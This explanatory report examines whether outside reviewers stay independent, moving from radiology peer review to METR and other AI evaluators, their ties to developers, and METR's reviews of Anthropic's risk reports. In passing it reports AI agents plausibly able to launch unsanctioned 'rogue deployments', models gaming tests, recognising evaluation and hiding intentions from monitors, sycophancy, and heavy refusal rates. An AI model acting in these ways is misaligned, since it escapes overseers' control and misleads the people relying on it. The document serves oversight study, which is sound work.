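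Readings of scans are easier to compare than hospital inspections, because a scan doesn't change between readings. In some breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues of a programme that called a woman back if the two readers disagreed. The programme caught 83.1 percent of cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, and 75.5 percent when the second reader did. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also rarer when the first reader's decision was hidden, at 1.5 per 1,000 screenings instead of 2.1.

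Hiding the decision raised false alarms from 2.2 to 2.6 percent of screenings. The number of cancers detected per 1,000 screenings did not differ between the two methods, so the benefit is less certain than it appears from sensitivity alone.

The study hid the first reader's decision but not their name. Second readers may have disagreed less when they saw the decision because they did not want to contradict a colleague, trusted the colleague's judgement, or looked less carefully at a scan that someone had already cleared. To isolate reluctance, researchers could show every second reader the first decision and randomly hide the first reader's name in half the cases. Honest disagreement and lack of time should affect both halves equally, so any difference would have to come from knowing whose work it was. The trials of signed journal reviews instead varied whether the author knew the reviewer's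 name.

Nuclear reviewers cannot avoid knowing whose plant they are in, but they could copy the practice of deciding privately. If each team member wrote down how serious a weakness was before the evening meeting, colleagues' opinions could not influence that first judgement. The notes would also show which findings became milder during the discussion.

Radiologists also check samples of each other's finished work. If they choose which cases to check, a low error rate could mean that the department is good, that they chose easy cases, or that they avoided reporting their friends' mistakes. Assigning the cases removes that choice but doesn't guarantee that radiologists complete the reviews. In the pilot study *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists completed 1,705 of 2,241 assigned reviews, or 76 percent. One completed only 26 percent of their share,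 while others completed all of theirs.

The pilot's scoring system also allowed reviewers to understate mistakes. A score of 2, 3 or 4 required the original radiologist to look at the scan again, but only a 3 or 4 went to a quality committee, which might then present the case for wider discussion. A reviewer who wanted to spare a colleague that embarrassment could score a serious mistake as a 2, and the scan would still be rechecked.

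Lack of time is the obvious reason for the unfinished reviews, since some radiologists had over 500 to do. But a review also goes unfinished when a radiologist opens a case, sees a friend's mistake and closes it again. Suppose that 3 percent of the completed cases contain an error and that 9 percent of the skipped ones do. The true error rate would be 0.76 × 3 + 0.24 × 9, or about 4.4 percent, and the department's reported rate would be only two-thirds of that. The department could check for this by having someone from another hospital review the skipped cases. If they contained no more errors than the rest, lack of time would probably explain the unfinished reviews.

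## Who reviews AI developers, and what ties them to the developers

Only a few companies build the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models, and few people outside them can judge whether they are managing the dangers. Organisations called *third-party evaluators* do much of the outside reviewing by testing a developer's models or examining its safety claims. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Others include Apollo Research and Transluce.

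### How small the pool is

Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Researcher Shortage Reaches Crisis Point as Frontier Risks Accelerate* puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,100. The article is undated but describes an August 2026 EU deadline as upcoming. The figure is a poor estimate of how many people could review a frontier developer, because many safety researchers work for the developers or have never examined a company. There seems to be no public count of potential reviewers, so the headcounts of individual evaluation organizations are better evidence.

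METR had 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the work that companies and governments request.

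Demand for outside evaluators is growing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of "embedded" outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The next month Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Placing six people at each would take 30 of its 35 staff.

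Lawmakers want more reviews too. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

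### Former employers, friends and funders

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*). Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, led policy research at OpenAI (MINT Research, 2026, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*). Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which runs one of the pooled funds that support METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites his career as typical of a revolving door between companies, charities and evaluators.

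Some of this movement is necessary for expertise, because it would be hard to learn how a frontier developer works without having worked at one. Some people leave a company because they disagree with it, and they may judge it more harshly afterwards. The prospect of a job at the company under review is more worrying. For its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. This gave the evaluator a reason to be lenient, which a nuclear engineer on loan from another plant usually doesn't have.

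*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives two more examples. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Another consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, handle mental health topics. None of these cases shows that anyone softened a finding.

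METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs on its *Careers* page, which should make a developer's offer less tempting. But a developer can also offer equity, which METR can't because it is a nonprofit.

Companies can also own shares in evaluators. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of one of OpenAI's reviewers. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A tie like this could make a review too harsh instead of too mild, since accounting firms gave their competitors worse grades.

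Friendships are harder to document, but METR has disclosed some. In a report quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), METR wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it worked in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI lab staff. A METR evaluator might therefore have met a developer's employees there throughout the year, whereas a visiting nuclear reviewer leaves after three weeks.

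Evaluators also share funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows that Epoch, a nonprofit that tests and tracks AI models, received about $34.6 million from one charity, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), between March 2025 and October 2026. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy, the staff who investigate grants are "often closely tied" to the other funders and grantees in their field.

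Much of the money for evaluators comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Bak-Coleman objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (September 2026) that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement.

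This money could bias a review in either direction. A donor who owns shares in a developer may lose money if an evaluator publishes something alarming, but a donor who gives because they fear AI may be more inclined to give again. A shared blind spot is more likely, because funders and evaluators may agree too readily about which dangers deserve attention. METR concentrates on loss of control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should also cover misuse, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. Some evaluators do look at other dangers, as Transluce does in its work on mental health. But if most experienced evaluators specialise in one kind of danger, other kinds could go unexamined even if every review is candid.

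### Access and free computing

In most cases, developers choose whether to give evaluators access to their models. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A developer can also make an evaluator's work difficult without banning it. Some testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Chan attributed both problems to the voluntary nature of the access.

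METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 without payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

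An evaluator wouldn't be expected to pay to use a model it is testing, much as a nuclear inspector wouldn't be expected to pay the plant for opening a valve. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. These are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them or do without, and a developer could stop providing them.

Developers also need evaluators to keep their secrets. METR limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a code name such as "playful-panda". This is sensible security and probably helps METR get access, but it leaves fewer colleagues who could notice if a reviewer left out a finding.

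### Compared with accountants and nuclear engineers

| | Accounting firms before 2004 | American nuclear plants | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Usually another accounting firm | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Mostly evaluators that build no frontier models |
| Could the roles reverse? | Not directly, but through longer loops | Yes, for borrowed engineers | Usually not |
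| Can the host refuse a review? | No, but it could usually choose the reviewer | Hardly, since the insurer covers only INPO members | Usually yes |
| Does a failure cost the reviewer's employer? | Partly, through lost trust in the profession | Yes, through a levy and stricter regulation | Not directly |

As in accounting and nuclear power, the people who review AI developers share career paths with the people they review. But the reviews are mostly not reciprocal. Anthropic, for example, will not inspect METR after METR inspects Anthropic. Strictly speaking, this is not industry peer review, although many of the reviewers are former practitioners. Reviewers risk losing access to the developer rather than receiving a harsh review in return.

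In the rule for when to report, *p* was the chance that the host or its friends would later review the reviewer. For an AI evaluator, *p* is the chance of needing the same developer again, which is close to 1 because there are so few developers. With the earlier invented numbers, the expected loss from reporting rises to 1 + 0.9 × 1 × 4 = 4.6, while the gain is still 3. The evaluator stays silent unless *v*, the professional value of candour, exceeds 2.6.

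However, *v* may be unusually high for METR, whose donors pay for evidence they can trust. Staff who believe that an AI catastrophe would harm everyone may also see *S*, the reviewer's share of the loss from an accident, as high. *R*, the harm from retaliation, could be small if cutting off a well-known evaluator would embarrass the developer. A new, unknown evaluator has much less of this protection, so enlarging the pool of evaluators would not necessarily make reviews franker.

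### The evaluators' own rules

METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. It refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Otherwise, an employee with valuable shares could gain influence over the company's reviewers by funding them. As worded, the rule does not cover investors or former employees who kept their shares.

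In its conflict policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, METR also asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and to consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test because no one has to prove that a bias changed the result. But METR's own staff have to guess how that person would react, and people who share offices with AI researchers may guess wrong.

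Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Charging fees makes Apollo less dependent on charity, but more dependent on its customers. Fixing the fee does not solve this, because a developer that disliked the last report can hire another evaluator, just as the plants in Gujarat could replace their auditors before the reform.

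The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has also written a common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR contributed to it. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. A checklist item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

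The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic could truthfully answer no to that question. Bak-Coleman criticises the standard for ignoring recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. METR disclosed the talks anyway, so readers of that report could take them into account, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning them.

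AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in it, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them. AI evaluators could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain OpenAI's systems to the team while others decide how serious a finding is.

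Even a perfect disclosure rule would not change evaluators' dependence on developers for access. Every evaluator could truthfully disclose that it hopes to be invited back, and readers still couldn't tell which ones had withheld criticism for that reason.

### Proposals for auditors and the Illinois law

Brundage and colleagues want a system of professional auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit modelled on accounting's PCAOB would oversee the auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the proposed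 rules could bind their own employers.

The proposal also calls for urgent work on making auditors' pay less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Gujarat reform combined such a fund with random assignment and repeat measurements. If developers could choose who received the money, evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

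Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to increase the supply of auditors quickly without losing quality, but strict independence rules would shrink a pool that is already too small. Suppose 60 qualified people work outside the developers. Twenty of them left a developer within the past two years and 15 own shares in one, with five people in both groups. Banning both groups would exclude 30 people. The remaining 30 would be just enough to place six evaluators in each of five companies, leaving nobody to replace them or check their work.

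Recusing people only from reviews of companies whose shares they own would exclude fewer reviewers than barring shareholders from all reviews. But someone with Anthropic shares who reviews Google might gain from a harsh report. Selling the shares would remove both problems, but reviewers would still have their friendships and the assumptions they learned at work.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent third-party audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Because developers will commission the audits, auditors will have the usual reason to keep a client happy. Who can do the audits will depend on how strictly Illinois interprets "independent". A test like the one in AEF-1's checklist would admit someone who left the developer last month. A 48-month rule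 like that of *PNAS* would flag that person, and a ban based on it would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

Irwin calls the Illinois requirement fairly light because it measures companies against their own promises. An auditor could honestly report that a company had kept a very weak promise. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough, which requires more expertise and leaves more room for leniency. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, told Irwin that another bill she is working on would have the government do some of the reviewing until there were enough independent organisations.

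### Whether outsiders would do better

The harshest critics think the existing ties should disqualify evaluators. SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, lacks independence, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the supposedly independent evaluators had similar ties to them. Neither critic has to show that METR softened its findings, because a favourable review can't reassure a public that doesn't trust the reviewer.

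People without this background, however, might miss much more. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one", with few people able to answer the technical questions. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. An inexperienced reviewer could easily mistake such a model's good behaviour in a test for proof that it was safe. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

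The accounting evidence partly supports both sides, since industry knowledge seemed to make reviewers stricter, while earlier relationships seemed to make them more lenient. In AI, few people have the knowledge without also having the relationships.

Some parts of a review don't need a frontier AI expert. An experienced auditor from banking or nuclear power could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a model's release, and whether anyone overruled a warning. Much of the compliance work that Illinois will require may be like this. If so, the auditors could come from a much larger pool, and the few people who understand the models could spend their time on the questions only they can answer.

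## What AI safety reviewers have said and left unsaid

METR has acknowledged in print that its relationships with AI developers affected its work. It has also published sharp criticism of Anthropic, including when Anthropic could have blocked publication. Few other public documents give as much evidence as these on whether AI reviewers soften their findings.

### The Frontier Risk Report and its footnote

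METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

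METR studied whether AI agents working inside these four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected more robust ones to become plausible within months. Publishing this was awkward because METR needs the companies' cooperation.

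The companies had no right to approve the public report. They got a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval, so this was an improvement. In a footnote, however, METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, which had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgment calls. The footnote describes these limits:

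- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and mentioned them to readers only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.
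- In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

METR added: "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

One reader commented online that METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR gave narrower reasons, weak support and low relevance, so a claim that was well supported or that mattered to the assessment should have stayed in. Cutting a claim that is both shaky and marginal is ordinary editing, and WANO's reviewers do much the same when they ask "so what" about an observation. But if METR held criticism to a higher standard than praise, its report would be too mild even if every sentence in it were true. Outsiders cannot check whether it did so without the drafts.

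The lack of comparisons has a clearer drawback. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, that companies' real monitoring systems were "of variable quality". A regulator would want to know which company's was worst. INPO's grades and the old accounting opinions both allowed such comparisons.

Redactions also removed some details that supported METR's main claims, without any note to readers. Because the details were supportive, removing them probably made the report less vivid without changing its conclusions.

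The option to leave silently could mislead readers much more. Suppose six companies join an exercise like this one, and the two with the worst problems leave after reading their private reports. The public report would describe the other four accurately, but readers would not know that the worst two were missing. There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but a silent exit would leave no evidence. The option might matter even if no company uses it, because being able to leave gives a company a strong position in negotiating what METR may disclose.

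METR's supporters read a more confident account in the *Progress Report*, which calls the assessment the most rigorous of its kind to date and adds that METR could state its conclusion about risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". Those earlier caveats seem to have concerned how much METR could see, so this does not contradict the footnote. But a donor who read only the *Progress Report* would not have learned that companies could leave silently. The IAEA's summary of its 2007 review of Japan likewise left out the most awkward point in the full text.

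### Five reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. Some concern *sabotage* or *misalignment*, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Others concern models that could automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology.

| Review | Subject | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Main criticism |
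|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees that the risk is low | Some claims may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Research automated by Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low | The evidence is inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models as of July 2026 | Best guess is that the risk is low | The report is far from adequate |
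| November 2026 | Research automated by models as of July 2026 | Agrees that the risk was low | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

Anthropic released the first review together with its own report and an internal review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. METR spent over two months on it, and both sides revised their documents several times. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

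METR explained that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report. It also wrote that Anthropic's prepublication check of the review, required by a nondisclosure agreement, had not changed the review's conclusions or tone. This is a reasonable explanation, since dropping a criticism after the problem is fixed does not soften a review. But METR published only the final version, so readers cannot tell how many of the missing criticisms Anthropic had addressed and how many METR withdrew without a fix.

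METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Anthropic answered but did not let METR publish the answers. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. It found no substantial inconsistencies but still had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust.

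METR's questions led to one important correction. Anthropic initially told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. METR asked for details, which a reviewer reluctant to press its host might not have done. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

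The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), worried mainly that Claude Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. METR reports that it saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public report, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

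### What changed between the two reviews of May 2026

METR published two versions of each of its March and May reviews, one assessing Anthropic's report as METR received it and another assessing the report with the corrections METR expected. Outsiders can compare them to see which criticisms are missing from the second. They cannot do this for the 2025 review or for most reviews in other industries.

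The May review concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research in AI or other key fields. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that someone who chose this answer could have believed the chance was 0 percent or 49 percent.

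METR also criticised how Anthropic ran the survey. One table invited employees to describe capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely", and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR thought these conversations could push employees towards answers that implied less risk. It had no reason to believe Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. A similar problem arises when a plant manager questions only the reviewers with bad news.

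Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. The treatment of this error is the main difference between METR's two versions:

| | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant issue | Removed, because METR expected a correction |
| Anthropic's report omits the word "modest" when describing the question | Minor issue | Removed, because METR expected a correction |
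| Survey as evidence of low risk | Weak | Weak |
| Does Anthropic's evidence support its conclusion? | No | No |
| Is the conclusion right? | Yes, on outside evidence | Yes, on outside evidence |

METR removed two narrow criticisms that Anthropic could fix by changing a few words, and kept a broader one that Anthropic could not fix that way. METR recommended that people read the original and promised another update if Anthropic's corrections differed in a way that mattered. This is a good way to let a host correct its mistakes without hiding that it made them. The updated version could still mislead someone who read nothing else, because its summary reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

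METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but for reasons that were not in the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. This position is consistent, but evidence from public use is available only after a company releases a model, so it would not help a reviewer judge a model used only internally.

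METR's grading system makes the review look milder than its text. METR reserves the grade "critical" for flaws likely to affect the report's main conclusion. It would have called some of the flaws critical if it had not had the outside evidence, but with that evidence it called none critical. Peer reviewers in accounting likewise listed many weaknesses but gave few bad grades. METR, however, put its verdict on the evidence in the opening summary, where a busy reader would see it.

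Anthropic could veto publication of this review and redact sensitive information, but it did neither. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked it. A veto with this condition is less dangerous than a silent exit, although METR still wanted future companies to have only the right to redact.

### Harsher criticism and heavier redaction

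Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes made the strongest criticism in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of its public report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

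Anthropic again had a veto and the right to redact any part. It redacted nothing. During its publication review, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and methodology in response to its comments, but changed none of their conclusions. They called their own review "relatively lightweight" because it was based only on Anthropic's internal report.

These reviews are better evidence that the reviewers were candid than that the risk was low. A company with a veto could block every review that rejected its conclusion, and the published ones would then all agree with it, whatever the true risk was. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but because it could have, METR's agreement is less reassuring. The published criticism doesn't have this weakness, because METR wrote it even though Anthropic could have blocked it.

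The terms changed in the same month, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the METR team embedded at the company would publish its results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

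Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

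Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, though it could have blocked it. It removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. The most likely reason is that METR had seen far more by then, including commercial secrets that were not in the earlier material. A reviewer with deeper access can form a better-founded opinion that the public is less able to check.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and hard-hitting. Companies would then find it much harder to get away with using "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra gave the example of METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and thought that a careful reader could interpret its findings about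 as well as its authors could. Readers of the November assessment are much less able to interpret its findings.

The redactions did not stop METR from contradicting Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reached a similar verdict on the overall risk once there was no veto, so the veto alone probably does not explain its earlier agreement. However, METR still depended on Anthropic for access.

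METR also revealed that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public than in private. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

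The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave a more comforting impression than the exact figure. The company had softened its account, and the reviewer exposed this. A visiting team that wanted to stay on good terms with its host could easily have let the wording pass.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The clearest case of true peers reviewing each other in AI is an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. In early summer 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on some of the other's publicly available models, and each relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings in parallel that August.

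Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model from both companies except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning too eager to agree with users.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. On questions that test whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes.

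The tone was polite, and both companies cautioned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models better. Even so, each publicly criticised the other and admitted weaknesses of its own, which doesn't look like an agreement to stay silent. It doesn't look like rivalry either, since a company trying to embarrass a competitor would be unlikely to announce that two of the competitor's models matched or beat its own.

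This evidence is limited for several reasons. Each company knew that the other was testing its models at the same time. Reciprocity should be strongest in that situation, so either company may have softened its report. Criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also did little damage by August, because OpenAI had just released GPT-5. Most importantly, the companies tested only products. Neither interviewed the other's staff, read its internal safety reports or asked who could overrule a warning. Nuclear reviewers do this kind of work, in which criticism becomes personal.

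The companies called the exchange a pilot, and neither seems to have published a second round. Anthropic has since tested OpenAI's newer models with its own automated tool, but a company can test a competitor's public product that way without being reviewed in return. Until there are more exchanges, nobody can tell whether either company reviews more gently or more harshly after a harsh review.

### Unpublished reviews and the missing benchmark

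METR's reviews are evidence against the simplest version of collegial capture, in which reviewers stay quiet about the faults of a company where they have friends. METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, yet METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. INPO's reviewers were as blunt with Peach Bottom's managers, but in private. Even SE Gyges, who considers METR incapable of checking Anthropic, appreciates METR's professionalism and candour.

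The record would better fit a subtler form of softening, in which a reviewer feels free to attack a host's arguments but hesitates to reject its main conclusion. In all five reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and then agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would write much the same thing if the risk really was low and the reports were badly argued. METR gave specific reasons for agreeing, such as the models' limited abilities, and outsiders can check some of them, which makes the honest explanation more likely. A case in which METR thought the risk was high would be a stronger test, but none of these five reviews is such a case.

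The five reviews also concern a single developer, which invited METR in and let it publish unwelcome findings. A developer that expected to do badly could refuse a review, or leave partway through if the terms allowed it. If evaluators wrote ten reviews, five of them harsh, and companies blocked four of the harsh ones, only one of the six published reviews would be harsh. Evaluators could avoid misleading readers in this way by publishing a list of every review they start and noting any that end without a report.

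Nothing in AI yet resembles the government's repeat inspections of hospitals or the PCAOB's inspections of accounting firms. An internal team also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, but its members were Anthropic employees, and METR read a draft of their review before finishing its own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the company's public mission, can request an external review of the company's risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not done so as of August 2026 and urges it to request one next time.

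Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as reviewers, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. If two of these organisations examined the same question without seeing each other's drafts, a large difference between their findings would show that at least one had missed or withheld something. Agreement would be less informative, because Anthropic would have chosen them both.
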